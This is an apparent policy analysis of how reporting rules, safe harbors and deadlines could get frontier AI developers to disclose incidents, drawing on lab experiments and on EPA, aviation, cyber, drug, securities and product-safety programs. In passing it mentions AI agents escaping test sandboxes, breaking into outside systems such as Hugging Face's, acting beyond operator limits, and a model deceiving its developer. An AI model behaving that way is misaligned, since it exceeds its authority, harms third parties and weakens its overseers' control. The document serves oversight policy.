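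Rewarding disclosure directly is simpler, but it can encourage companies to narrow or shade what they report. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that a company might report its milder violations to draw inspectors away from its worst ones. A developer could do the same by reporting one clumsy login by an agent and leaving out a more skillful intrusion. A safe harbor limited to what the developer reported would give it less protection for the intrusion.

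OpenAI and Anthropic searched their archives in 2026 despite the incentive not to look, but they did so after the Hugging Face attack, when outsiders were more likely to discover similar incidents.

### Does a safe harbor excuse carelessness?

Some American states have offered complete immunity to companies that report their own pollution violations. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* reports that environmental groups consider many such protections "a free pass for polluters". This objection is partly valid in the invented AI case too. Cutting the loss from reporting to $20 million also reduces the average cost of having an accident from $30.3 million to $20 million, which gives the developer less reason to prevent one. A cut to just under $30.3 million would be enough to make the developer report.

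A legislature can avoid much of this problem by waiving penalties for late or missed reports when a company comes forward, while still making it pay for the harm it caused. Suppose an accident does $20 million of damage to other people, and the government has a 30% chance of discovering an unreported accident. A developer that reports the accident pays $20 million. One that stays silent must pay more than about $67 million if caught, so that silence costs it more than $20 million on average. A careless developer then pays at least the full cost of its accidents on average, whether or not it reports them. Arlen and Kraakman also favor keeping substantial liability for companies that have met every duty to monitor and report.

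Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 policy on self-audits, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, a company could avoid the part of a fine based on a violation's seriousness if it found the violation through systematic audits, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused or might cause serious harm. Copying the exclusion for serious harm would be a mistake for frontier AI, because it could deny reduced penalties to companies that report near misses with dangerous models, and officials have strong reasons to want those reports.

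The Super Intelligence Force's proposal to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months is harder to judge. Developers would still have to compensate their victims if it limited only government penalties. If it also limited victims' claims, it would be closer to the free pass that environmental groups complained about.

Developers that must pay for the harm they report still have a reason to stay silent when that harm is large. But an accident that injures many people is hard to hide, so the probability of detection is usually high. A near miss is much easier to hide, but it leaves little or no damage to pay for, so a safe harbor can remove nearly all of the legal cost of reporting it. The theft of a model's weights is a harder case, because it could lead to great harm and still go unnoticed by anyone outside the company.

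## What experiments and surveys show about withholding bad news

The calculations about silence and safe harbors assume that companies and officials work out what serves them best and then do it. Economists have tested this assumption by paying volunteers, usually students, to play games in which they can hide bad news. These experiments record every accident, including those the players hid, which no study of real companies can do.

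### Do people see through silence?

In theory, an audience should treat silence as a bad sign, so a company with anything better than the worst news should disclose it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence without repeated feedback on their judgments.

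The senders seem to have understood this and taken advantage of it. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

A trusting audience makes hiding bad news worthwhile even when disclosure is no burden. In the earlier example, developers' risks run evenly from 0 to 1. If officials assume that every silent developer has a risk of 0.6, those above 0.6 stay silent, and their average risk is 0.8. Skeptical officials would realize their estimate was too low and raise it, which would push more developers to report. Officials who never learn what the silent developers were hiding have no reason to change their estimate.

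Agency staff are probably more suspicious than the receivers in this game, but they get poor feedback. They learn that a developer hid an accident only if someone exposes it, so they see few of their mistakes. The incidents of 2026 gave officials an unusual amount of feedback at once, which may make them more suspicious of silence.

### Who reports when silence pays

In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) put 115 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Queensland, in charge of an imaginary business. In each round they chose how likely an accident would be, and safer choices earned less. After an accident, a participant could report it and pay A$12, or keep quiet and face a 50% chance of an inspection and a A$15 fine. Keeping quiet cost A$7.50 on average, A$4.50 less than reporting. The researchers chose these amounts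 so that anyone who reported was probably doing it for some reason other than money.

Few did. Participants reported 15 percent of their accidents, and 47 percent of them never reported one. Only five people reported every time.

The wording of the choice also mattered. The computer asked 59 participants whether they would like to report the accident, and they could answer no. The other 56 had to file a report stating either "I had an accident" or "I did not have an accident", so hiding one meant telling a lie. The fines and inspections were identical, but participants who had to file reported 20 percent of accidents, compared with 10 percent among those who could stay silent. In a simple comparison, this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.09). It was statistically significant, at about 10 percentage points, when the researchers accounted for factors such as age and attitude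 to risk.

The reporting requirement made the clearest difference among participants who had already cheated. Before the main game, participants solved number puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins, believing nobody would check until they had left. A third took more than they had earned. Among these participants, the reporting rate was 5 percent when reporting was voluntary and 18 percent when it was compulsory. Among those who had taken only what they were owed, the rates were 13 and 21 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

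Although the AI laws make reporting compulsory, they mostly resemble the voluntary version of the experiment, because a developer that decides an event is not a critical safety incident files nothing and so makes no false statement. If developers had to state periodically that no such incident had occurred, hiding one would require someone to sign a false statement. The experiment suggests that this would help a little, but participants still hid four out of five accidents when hiding them required a lie.

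### A lower fine brings more reports and more accidents

*An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) tested three different fines for accidents that participants disclosed themselves. The 180 participants, students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose how likely an accident would be and whether to disclose it if it happened. The chance of an audit was 60 percent and the fine for an accident found that way was $2.50, so not disclosing an accident cost $1.50 on average.

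| Fine for a disclosed accident | Expected accidents | Share disclosed | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to disclose | 92 | None | 108 |
| $2.35 | 83 | 22% | 96 |
| $1.50 | 91 | 47% | 82 |
| $0.97 | 112 | 72% | 61 |

The results under the middle fine support Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a penalty equal to the average cost of silence need not make people careless. The number of accidents hardly changed, participants disclosed almost half of them, and the authority needed 24 percent fewer audits.

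Under the lowest fine, many more accidents became known, but participants also took less care and caused about 20 more. About 13 accidents would have escaped both disclosure and audit, compared with about 37 if participants had no option to disclose. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what an authority can do with the reports. An agency might accept more near misses with AI models if it heard about most of them, because each report could help prevent something worse. That would be a bad trade for accidents that injure people.

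In another set of rounds, participants had to pay 20 cents to find out whether they had had an accident. The researchers had to cut the fine for disclosure from $1.50 to $0.97 to make looking and disclosing as attractive as doing neither. Expected accidents then rose to about 99, compared with 92 under audits alone. Frontier developers face the same problem on a larger scale, since OpenAI's search of its archives cost more than $500,000 a day. An authority that relies only on lower penalties to persuade companies to search may have to accept that they take somewhat less care to prevent accidents.

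Murphy and Stranlund's participants disclosed more readily than the Australian students, partly because under two of the three fines, disclosing cost no more than staying silent. Another reason may be that they had to commit to disclosing before they knew whether an accident had happened. A developer usually decides after it knows the bad news. Anthropic did commit in advance when it promised in June to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but a company can reconsider, whereas the experiment's software carried out participants' commitments automatically.

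### When someone else can report first

A company may also report because it fears that somebody else will. Competition authorities use this fear against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Under a leniency policy, the first member to confess escapes some or all of its fine.

In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome play competing firms in pairs. Pairs could discuss prices before choosing them, and doing so counted as forming a cartel. Each firm earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. A firm that agreed on 9 but secretly charged 7 earned 296, while its partner earned 20.

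Each participant played under one of four rules. In the first, cartels carried no penalty. In the other three, the authority had a 10 percent chance per period of detecting a cartel and fined each member 200 points. Members could also report the cartel. Under the rule with fines only, a member who reported still paid the full fine. Under leniency, a member who reported alone paid nothing, and under the reward rule that member also received the partner's fine.

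| Rule | Share of pairs in a cartel | Chance per period that a member reported it | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 96% | Reporting not possible | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Reward | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Leniency made reporting much more common and cartels much rarer, though participants needed some practice to use it well. In the first five periods, about 60 percent of those who undercut their partner also reported the cartel before the partner could see the betrayal. In the last five periods, more than 90 percent did.

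But leniency left average prices almost the same as when cartels carried no penalty, because the cartels that survived were more stable and charged more. Bigoni and colleagues therefore warn that a rise in detected cartels is not a good measure of success. They note that prices were lower under leniency in an earlier experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, though its participants played in groups of three and could not report until everyone had seen the prices. In both experiments, leniency discouraged cartels.

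Under fines only, 29 percent of participants whose partner had betrayed them reported the cartel, even though they lost 200 points too. The threat of such revenge seems to have kept partners loyal. When the researchers removed the option to report in some of the Rome sessions, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Two AI developers that both knew about an embarrassing accident could similarly keep each other quiet if either could ruin the other by reporting it.

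Rewards had the strongest effect, but they also led participants to act in bad faith. Members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first period, largely because participants formed cartels to betray their partners and collect the money. A government that paid companies for reporting one another's AI accidents could expect exaggerated or engineered reports as well as true ones.

Leniency works on a cartel because every member knows the secret and shares the blame. Many AI accidents happen inside one company, where only its own employees could report first, and they usually face no fine themselves. The closest parallel to a cartel in 2026 was the faulty test setup that Irregular ran for several developers. If the law had offered leniency only to the first company to report, Anthropic would have had another reason to move fast in July, but the later companies would have had less reason to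 report at all. A graduated scheme, which reduces sanctions for group members who cooperate early, might avoid this. Landeo and Spier (2018) designed an experiment on such policies in *Ordered Leniency*.

### Students and companies with lawyers

All this evidence comes from students playing for small sums, and corporations may behave differently, as Bigoni and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. In the Australian experiment, participants who answered more questions correctly in a quiz about the rules reported fewer accidents. Silence was the profitable choice in that game, so those who understood it best may have reported less for that reason. A developer with a legal department understands the rules very well, so it would probably be more likely than a student to stay silent when the fine is weak and to report when a safe harbor is well designed.

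Companies also lack some things that made silence easy in the laboratory. Participants knew the exact chance of an inspection, and it stayed the same however often they had hidden an accident. A frontier developer has to guess that chance, and officials who catch it hiding an accident will watch it more closely. Participants in the accident games acted alone and nobody could inform on them, while dozens of engineers may know about an accident at a developer. A company that lies to a regulator also risks criminal charges, which Cruise faced, whereas students who lied risked only the same A$15 fine as those who kept quiet.

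On the other hand, participants who reported in these games lost only the fine. They did not risk exposing trade secrets, delaying a launch or facing journalists. A developer could lose far more by reporting than participants did in any of the games.

A larger limitation of the accident games is that participants could only report an accident or stay silent. They could not describe an accident mildly, mention one and leave out another, or ask for more time to investigate. Companies can do all of these, and a good lawyer can often find wording that is true but tells officials very little. Some students admitted an accident because they were uncomfortable with lying, which was their only alternative, but that discomfort may disappear if the form allows such wording. The experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence about whether money and the threat of exposure affect silence, but almost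 none about shading.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers can use surveys to ask about motives that they cannot observe in a game, but people's answers may not match their behavior. Friesen and Gangadharan compared answers with behavior by giving the participants in their game a questionnaire. About half agreed that "there are no degrees of lying", although almost everyone had hidden at least one accident in the game. About a third said that they had lied in an application, while only 8 percent admitted lying on a tax return. The answers were still somewhat informative, since attitudes to lying were related to how often people reported accidents in the game. About three-quarters also indicated that money affected their willingness to lie, which is consistent with their behavior in the game.

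A company has more reason than an anonymous student to choose its answers carefully, because its responses to surveys and official consultations may influence the rules it will have to follow. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about what discourages sharing call for caution for the same reason.

Developers' conduct in 2026 did not always match their stated positions. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting, but it had been slow to report the Medicare breach when no law required it to. A developer can also act better than its position would suggest. Anthropic had a strong reason to fear candor after the export controls in June, yet it gave prompt notice of its break-ins in July. A company may sincerely fear restrictions without letting that fear decide what it does.

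## What reporting rules in other industries have achieved

Companies in other industries have far more at stake in deciding whether to report bad news than the students in these experiments did, and regulators have decades of records of what those companies did. Some programs invite reports and protect the people or companies that make them, while others set a deadline and punish companies that miss it. Nobody assigned companies to these rules at random, so every result could have other explanations.

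| Program | Who reports | Deadline | What the rule offers or threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Companies that broke environmental rules | 21 days after discovery | Waives the part of the fine based on seriousness |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers | 10 days, to qualify for protection | No fine or license suspension for most unintentional violations |
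| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies and public bodies | None | Limits on liability and an exemption from freedom-of-information requests |
| Drug reaction reports | Drug companies | 15 days | Enforcement by the drug regulator |
| Cyber incident rule for listed companies | Companies with shares traded in the United States | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Enforcement by the securities regulator |
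| Reports of dangerous consumer products | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | 24 hours, after at most 10 working days of investigation | Civil fines, and criminal charges in serious cases |

### What companies disclosed to the EPA

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. In 2000 it extended the deadline for disclosure from 10 days to 21. A company that finds a violation without a systematic audit can avoid only 75 percent of the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. Every company must still pay back what it saved by breaking the rule, so it cannot profit from a violation that it later discloses.

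By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited these numbers as evidence of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy with more than 21,000 that the agency had handled through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

| | Disclosed under the policy | Ordinary enforcement |
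|---|---|---|
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping faults | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 in agency cases, $527,236 in court cases |

The telephone company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. But companies rarely disclosed releasing pollution, even though much of the EPA's own enforcement dealt with such releases.

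Pfaff and Sanchirico offer a calculation that may explain why. Suppose the EPA would waive a share x of a fine F, and would discover an unreported violation with probability p. A company pays (1 − x)F if it reports and pF on average if it stays silent, so reporting is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine. GTE paid only the $52,264 it had saved by not filing its notices, and the EPA waived the other $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total. Reporting was cheaper for GTE if it saw even a 3 percent chance of discovery. A factory that had saved a lot by not replacing its pollution equipment might get only half its fine waived, so it would report only if it thought discovery was more likely than not.

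This is a version of the reporting condition for AI developers, except that the cost the government won't remove is the money saved rather than lost secrets and customers. The evidence for it is thin, because Pfaff and Sanchirico knew how the fine was divided in only eight disclosed cases. They also could not rule out other explanations. Paperwork faults may be cheaper to find. Companies may have feared private lawsuits, since neighbors can sue over illegal emissions that a company has disclosed but usually not over a missing form that it has since filed. Some companies may also have confessed to small faults as a distraction, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned in 2000.

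Whatever the reason, the number of reports was a poor measure of what the EPA had learned. An AI agency that received 500 notices of minor sandbox faults could not tell from that total whether developers were also reporting escapes. It would need to compare the notices with incidents it had learned about in other ways, as Pfaff and Sanchirico did.

### Companies disclosed more after inspections

Several researchers have asked which companies used the Audit Policy. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, assembled data on the policy to study how enforcement affects self-reporting. An earlier version of their study, *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action. Larger facilities and those the EPA had singled out for closer scrutiny also disclosed more.

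The same study compared state immunity laws, which reduce or remove penalties for companies that report themselves, with state privilege laws, which keep a company's internal audits out of court. It found some evidence that immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege laws did.

In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) likewise found that facilities handling hazardous waste were more likely to disclose violations if the government inspected them often than if it seldom visited. Facilities that disclosed violations also had a lower chance of inspection afterward, a reward the EPA had declined to promise. When a commenter asked the agency in the 1980s to take companies' audits into account in its enforcement, it replied that agreeing to forgo inspections was "fraught with legal and policy obstacles".

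Stafford explains this with a model in which a regulator watches some facilities more closely because of their past violations. A facility in that group can improve its standing by disclosing, but a facility with a good record has less to gain. As the model predicts, disclosure in her data reduced later inspections more for facilities with poor records. She warns that companies might therefore disclose strategically to reduce inspections.

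However, inspections may not have caused the disclosures. Inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect problems, and those facilities have more to disclose. An inspection can also alert a company to a rule it didn't know it was breaking. Not every analysis of the Audit Policy has found a link between inspections and disclosures, and researchers disagree about whether facilities that disclosed violations polluted less afterward.

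Guerrero and Innes studied pollution rather than disclosure, using data on industries in different states from 1989 to 2003. They found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity tended to increase it because companies had less reason to prevent violations. Their result for privilege could be reconciled with *Turning Themselves In* if companies whose audits are safe from lawsuits look for problems and fix them without telling anyone.

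Quiet repairs may be enough for many pollution violations. They would be less satisfactory if a frontier developer's agent had broken out of a test environment and entered another organization's systems, because other developers might have the same fault and that organization might never learn of the intrusion.

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

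In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a program for reporting safety problems. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports on the FAA's behalf. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System's database.

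The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation of another rule in the previous five years.

Aviation workers have sent NASA well over a million reports. It is hard to know how many they sent because of the immunity offered for reporting, since no comparable group of American pilots could report to NASA without it. NASA cautions that the reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

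Immunity is most useful to a pilot who might be caught. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that a controller may have seen it on radar, so a report to NASA offers protection for little effort. If nobody saw the mistake, the pilot has much less to gain. But people also report confusing charts and other hazards when they have broken no rule and need no immunity, probably out of professional habit or in the hope that someone will fix the problem.

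### Legal protection that few companies used

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell the government and one another about hacking threats, such as an internet address that an attacker used or a newly discovered software flaw. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the main protections: limits on liability for sharing, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and a guarantee that companies don't lose legal privileges over what they share. The law also includes protections concerning regulators' use of the information, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

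These protections cover several of the consequences that AI developers fear. Yet few organizations contributed to the free automated service that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency set up in 2016. The DHS Office of Inspector General found in *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) that only 2 of 188 participants shared anything with the agency in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, while the others only received information.

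The inspector general's later figures, in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), show that participation outside the federal government rose until 2020 and then fell sharply:

| Year | Participants outside the federal government | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 223 | 4.6 million |
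| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The amount shared depended heavily on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 because a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform, which supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants.

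Weak legal protection may partly explain the low numbers, but it is probably not the main reason. The service had no dedicated staff in 2017 and 2018, and its manager spent only a fifth of her time on it in 2018. Of 17 participants that gave the inspector general feedback on quality, 11 said the information lacked the context they needed to act on it. Companies have little reason to contribute to a service that gives them little they can use, even with full legal protection. According to The Record, inspectors in 2024 attributed the later decline partly to the lack of a plan to recruit and keep contributors. Companies may also have shared information through other channels, which these figures leave out.

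The law's temporary expiry was a rough test of whether the protections mattered. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down, and Congress revived it in the agreement that reopened the government. Computer Weekly reported that the lapse seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Errol Weiss, the security chief of an organization through which health companies share information about cyber threats, said the lapse had almost no effect on its members, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*.

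The lapse was short, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections. Weiss's members were also sharing with one another, which may feel safer than sharing with the government. Cybersecurity Dive, however, raised the possibility that businesses that had stopped sharing might not resume for an extension of only two months. The lapse is therefore weak evidence that liability protection is unnecessary, though it does suggest that companies used to sharing don't stop as soon as the protection disappears.

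The law lapsed again in early 2026. Congress has extended it only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives has passed a defense bill that would extend it through 2035. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, wants any long-term renewal to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

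The outcome matters for AI because the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, relies on the law's protections. Industry associations told Congress that another lapse would put Gold Eagle at risk, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The law defines cyber threat indicators to include methods of exploiting a vulnerability. That definition could arguably cover parts of a developer's report that its AI agent had broken into a portal, but it would not obviously cover a report that a model had deceived its developer or could help design a pathogen.

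### Nine in ten drug reports arrived on time

Drug companies selling in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration about any serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days of learning of it. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to mid-2014. About 10 percent, or roughly 160,000, arrived late. Reports were more likely to be late if the patient had died.

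This result could mean that companies were slower to report news that might harm their sales. But a death can also take longer to investigate, because the company may have to wait for medical records or an autopsy. As with OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach, the dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The study compared reports of deaths with other reports but included no companies without a deadline, so it cannot show how much the rule sped up reporting. The data also leave out reactions that companies never reported. Still, about nine in ten reports arrived on time, which suggests that companies can meet a short deadline when reporting is routine.

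This is possible partly because a company needs only four things to file a first report: an identifiable patient, a person who reported the reaction, a suspect drug and a description of what happened. The company does not have to prove that its drug caused the reaction before filing, and it sends further details as it learns them.

### What listed companies kept from investors

Publicly traded companies often have a stronger reason to hide a cyberattack than drug companies have to hide a single adverse reaction, because news of an attack can immediately lower their share price. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent for the disclosed attacks and, in the month of discovery, by about 3.6 percent for the withheld ones.

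The study concludes that managers disclose milder attacks and withhold more damaging ones. From the price changes, it estimates that they disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. This fits the economic models of silence, in which a company can hide bad news more easily when its audience has no reason to suspect anything.

The difference in share prices may overstate how much worse the withheld attacks were, because investors may also have been punishing companies for hiding them. The data exclude attacks that stayed secret. If those were mostly minor, companies may be less inclined to hide the worst attacks in particular than the comparison suggests.

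The companies in the study that withheld news of these attacks were already supposed to tell investors about material ones, but had no fixed deadline. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set a deadline of four business days. The four days start when a company decides that an incident is material, and it must decide "without unreasonable delay". The attorney general can allow a delay if immediate disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

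Companies soon began filing before they had decided whether an incident was material. Many reported little more than an intrusion whose effects they were still assessing. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to put such notices in a different part of the form, so that investors would not mistake them for reports of material incidents. The rule seems to have brought some news out sooner, but with little detail. The early filings are weak evidence that the rule caused this, because attacks and public attention to them were also changing.

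Even under a strict deadline, a company can delay disclosure by taking longer to decide that an incident is material. Frontier developers have similar discretion when deciding whether an event meets a state's definition of a critical safety incident.

A deadline also does not stop companies from using reassuring language. In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over their earlier descriptions of a large hacking campaign. Avaya, one of the four, had told investors that the intruder accessed a limited number of email messages, although it knew the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Avaya paid $1 million. The SEC could bring this case because it obtained evidence of what Avaya knew when it wrote the statement.

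### Late reports of dangerous products

Companies that make or sell consumer products in the United States must report serious hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests one. They may take up to 10 working days to investigate before deciding whether to report. The commission can seek civil fines for late reports, and in recent years the maximum for a related series of violations has been about $17 million.

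Peloton, which sells exercise equipment, began receiving reports in 2018 that one of its treadmills was pulling people and objects underneath it. By the time it reported the problem to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child. In 2023 it agreed to pay about $19 million, less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, for reporting late and for distributing recalled treadmills.

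Prosecutors went further in the case of Gree, a Chinese manufacturer whose dehumidifiers could catch fire. Gree companies agreed in 2021 to a $91 million settlement of criminal charges over their failure to report the defect promptly. Two years later, a jury convicted two executives of failing to report it. The threat of prosecuting individuals may change behavior more than a fine the company can easily afford, but these executives were prosecuted only after they had failed to report, so the case doesn't show whether that threat would have made them report earlier.

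The known penalties show that some companies delayed reporting for a long time despite a legal duty to report. These penalties can't be used to count the companies that reported on time because they feared a fine. Like the list of AI incidents in 2026, they include only cases that the authorities eventually learned about.

Companies also have reasons to report besides avoiding penalties. A company can report a product while denying that it is defective, and federal law limits what the commission may publish from the report until it has taken certain formal steps. If the company begins a recall within 20 working days, the commission's staff can also refrain from making a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. A compulsory rule can therefore include some of the protections that voluntary programs offer.

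### Does protection work without detection?

The records suggest that legal protection works better when companies expect the government to find out anyway. Facilities disclosed more violations to the EPA after inspections, and immunity is most useful to pilots when someone may have seen their mistake. Participants in the cyber-sharing service had broad legal protection but were unlikely to be punished for staying silent, and few contributed.

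However, comparing these programs is risky because they differ in many other ways. A pilot can describe a mistake in a few paragraphs, but some organizations had to upgrade their software to exchange cyber indicators. Pilots also report their own errors, while a company sharing a hacker's address has usually done nothing wrong. The comparison within the EPA's program is more convincing because all the facilities faced the same federal policy, although the government did not inspect them at random.

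Reporting doesn't always depend on detection. The health organizations went on sharing when their protection lapsed, and aviation workers report hazards for which nobody would have punished them. They benefit directly when others share in return, or when someone fixes a hazard they would otherwise face again. Frontier developers have some of the same interest, as the faulty test setup shared by several of them showed in 2026, but they are also close competitors.

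A high chance of detection also does not guarantee full disclosure. An inspected facility could stay on good terms with the EPA by disclosing only a minor violation, such as a missing form. The evidence that inspections increase disclosure is mostly based on whether a facility disclosed anything, so it cannot show that the facility disclosed its worst violation.

### Do deadlines bring earlier reports or thinner ones?

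Deadlines may lead companies to report early with little detail or to report late, depending on what they have to know before they file. Drug companies mostly meet a 15-day deadline by submitting a few basic facts and adding the rest later. Listed companies have sometimes filed notices with very little detail within days of a cyberattack, but they can also file later by taking longer to decide that the attack is material. Product makers have a 24-hour deadline, yet some have taken months or years to accept that they had anything to report.

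A first report that lacks detail does little harm if the recipient knows it is incomplete and the company has to finish it. It does more harm when it looks complete, as Cruise's did.

None of these studies compares similar incidents under short and long deadlines, so they don't show whether shorter deadlines cause companies to leave facts out. A company may file a report with few details because it lacks information, because its lawyers removed some, or because the form requires very little. Comparing first reports with later ones could help separate these causes, since a company that already knew a fact when it first filed didn't omit it for lack of time.

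### Where AI is different

Removing a pilot's name from a report hides one person among hundreds of thousands. Anonymity would protect frontier AI developers much less because there are so few of them. But their small number also means officials could inspect every developer regularly, which the EPA could never do with every site that stores a battery.

Serious AI incidents are also rare. A drug regulator can detect a dangerous pattern in thousands of reports even if a tenth of them arrive late. An AI agency might receive only a handful of important reports in a year, and a missing one could be the only warning of a new kind of failure. Small numbers would also make a new AI reporting rule hard to evaluate. If reports rose from three to six, officials could not tell whether developers were being more open, having more accidents, or looking harder for them.

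Outsiders can discover many of the problems these programs cover. Inspectors can sample a factory's wastewater, controllers can see an aircraft on radar, and customers complain when a treadmill injures someone. But people outside an AI developer may have no way to detect a dangerous capability in an unreleased model. The EPA's experience suggests that a discount on fines would do less to encourage disclosure in such a case, because the developer has little reason to fear a fine.

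The EPA also gives its discount only for violations that a company found through voluntary checks. If an AI law had the same condition, a developer would get no credit for reporting a bad result from a required test. The developer might then prefer that the law require fewer tests.

The aviation program protects an individual who fears losing a license, and the FAA can remove most of that fear by not suspending it. A frontier developer fears losing customers, secrets and a launch date, most of which no regulator can restore. Aviation's record may therefore be a better guide to what AI engineers would report than to what their employers would. An engineer who noticed an agent's escape, or caused it by misconfiguring a test, would face risks much closer to a pilot's. But the report would usually implicate the company too, and the company can fire the engineer, so protection from government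 penalties would remove only part of the risk.

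## Which reporting rules for AI would keep early disclosure in a developer's interest

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that discourage developers from reporting: rivals may learn their secrets, their reputation may suffer, the report may expose them to lawsuits, and they may bear this damage while competitors stay silent. Three of the ten researchers did this work at Google DeepMind, so the list probably reflects some inside experience.

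A mandatory rule removes much of the worry about silent competitors, because it applies to all of them. What it does about the other three depends on its details. Seven features matter most:

1. a short first notice, followed by a full report
2. confidentiality, with an override that the law states in advance
3. limits on how officials may use a report
4. a safe harbor for prompt and complete reports
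5. penalties that rise with the size of the company
6. a minimum duty to test models and keep records
7. one secure office that receives reports and confirms receipt

### A short notice before the full report

A developer that has to explain an accident in its report will wait until it understands the accident. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare first notice, which would remove most of that delay. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would similarly have developers file within seven days of discovering dangerous activity and add details as they learned them, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

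The notice could give the time, the model, the outside systems affected, whether the incident is over, and a contact. In the full report, the developer would answer harder questions. Arnold and Llerena list many that the Hugging Face attack raised, including how difficult the sandbox was to escape, whether the agents' instructions or incentives pushed them toward breaking out, how their safeguards differed from those of public models, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. An honest answer to that last question would have revealed the signs that OpenAI missed in May.

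Because a short notice takes little work, a law can require one for many more events than the state laws now cover. The federal agencies that published voluntary incident practices in October have already written a usable definition. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator set. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications both seem to qualify. An agent following a hacker's hidden instructions would not, so a law would need a separate category for such cases.

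*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further and counts near misses as incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) is narrower, since it covers models only after deployment. Such a rule would not have covered most of the accidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing.

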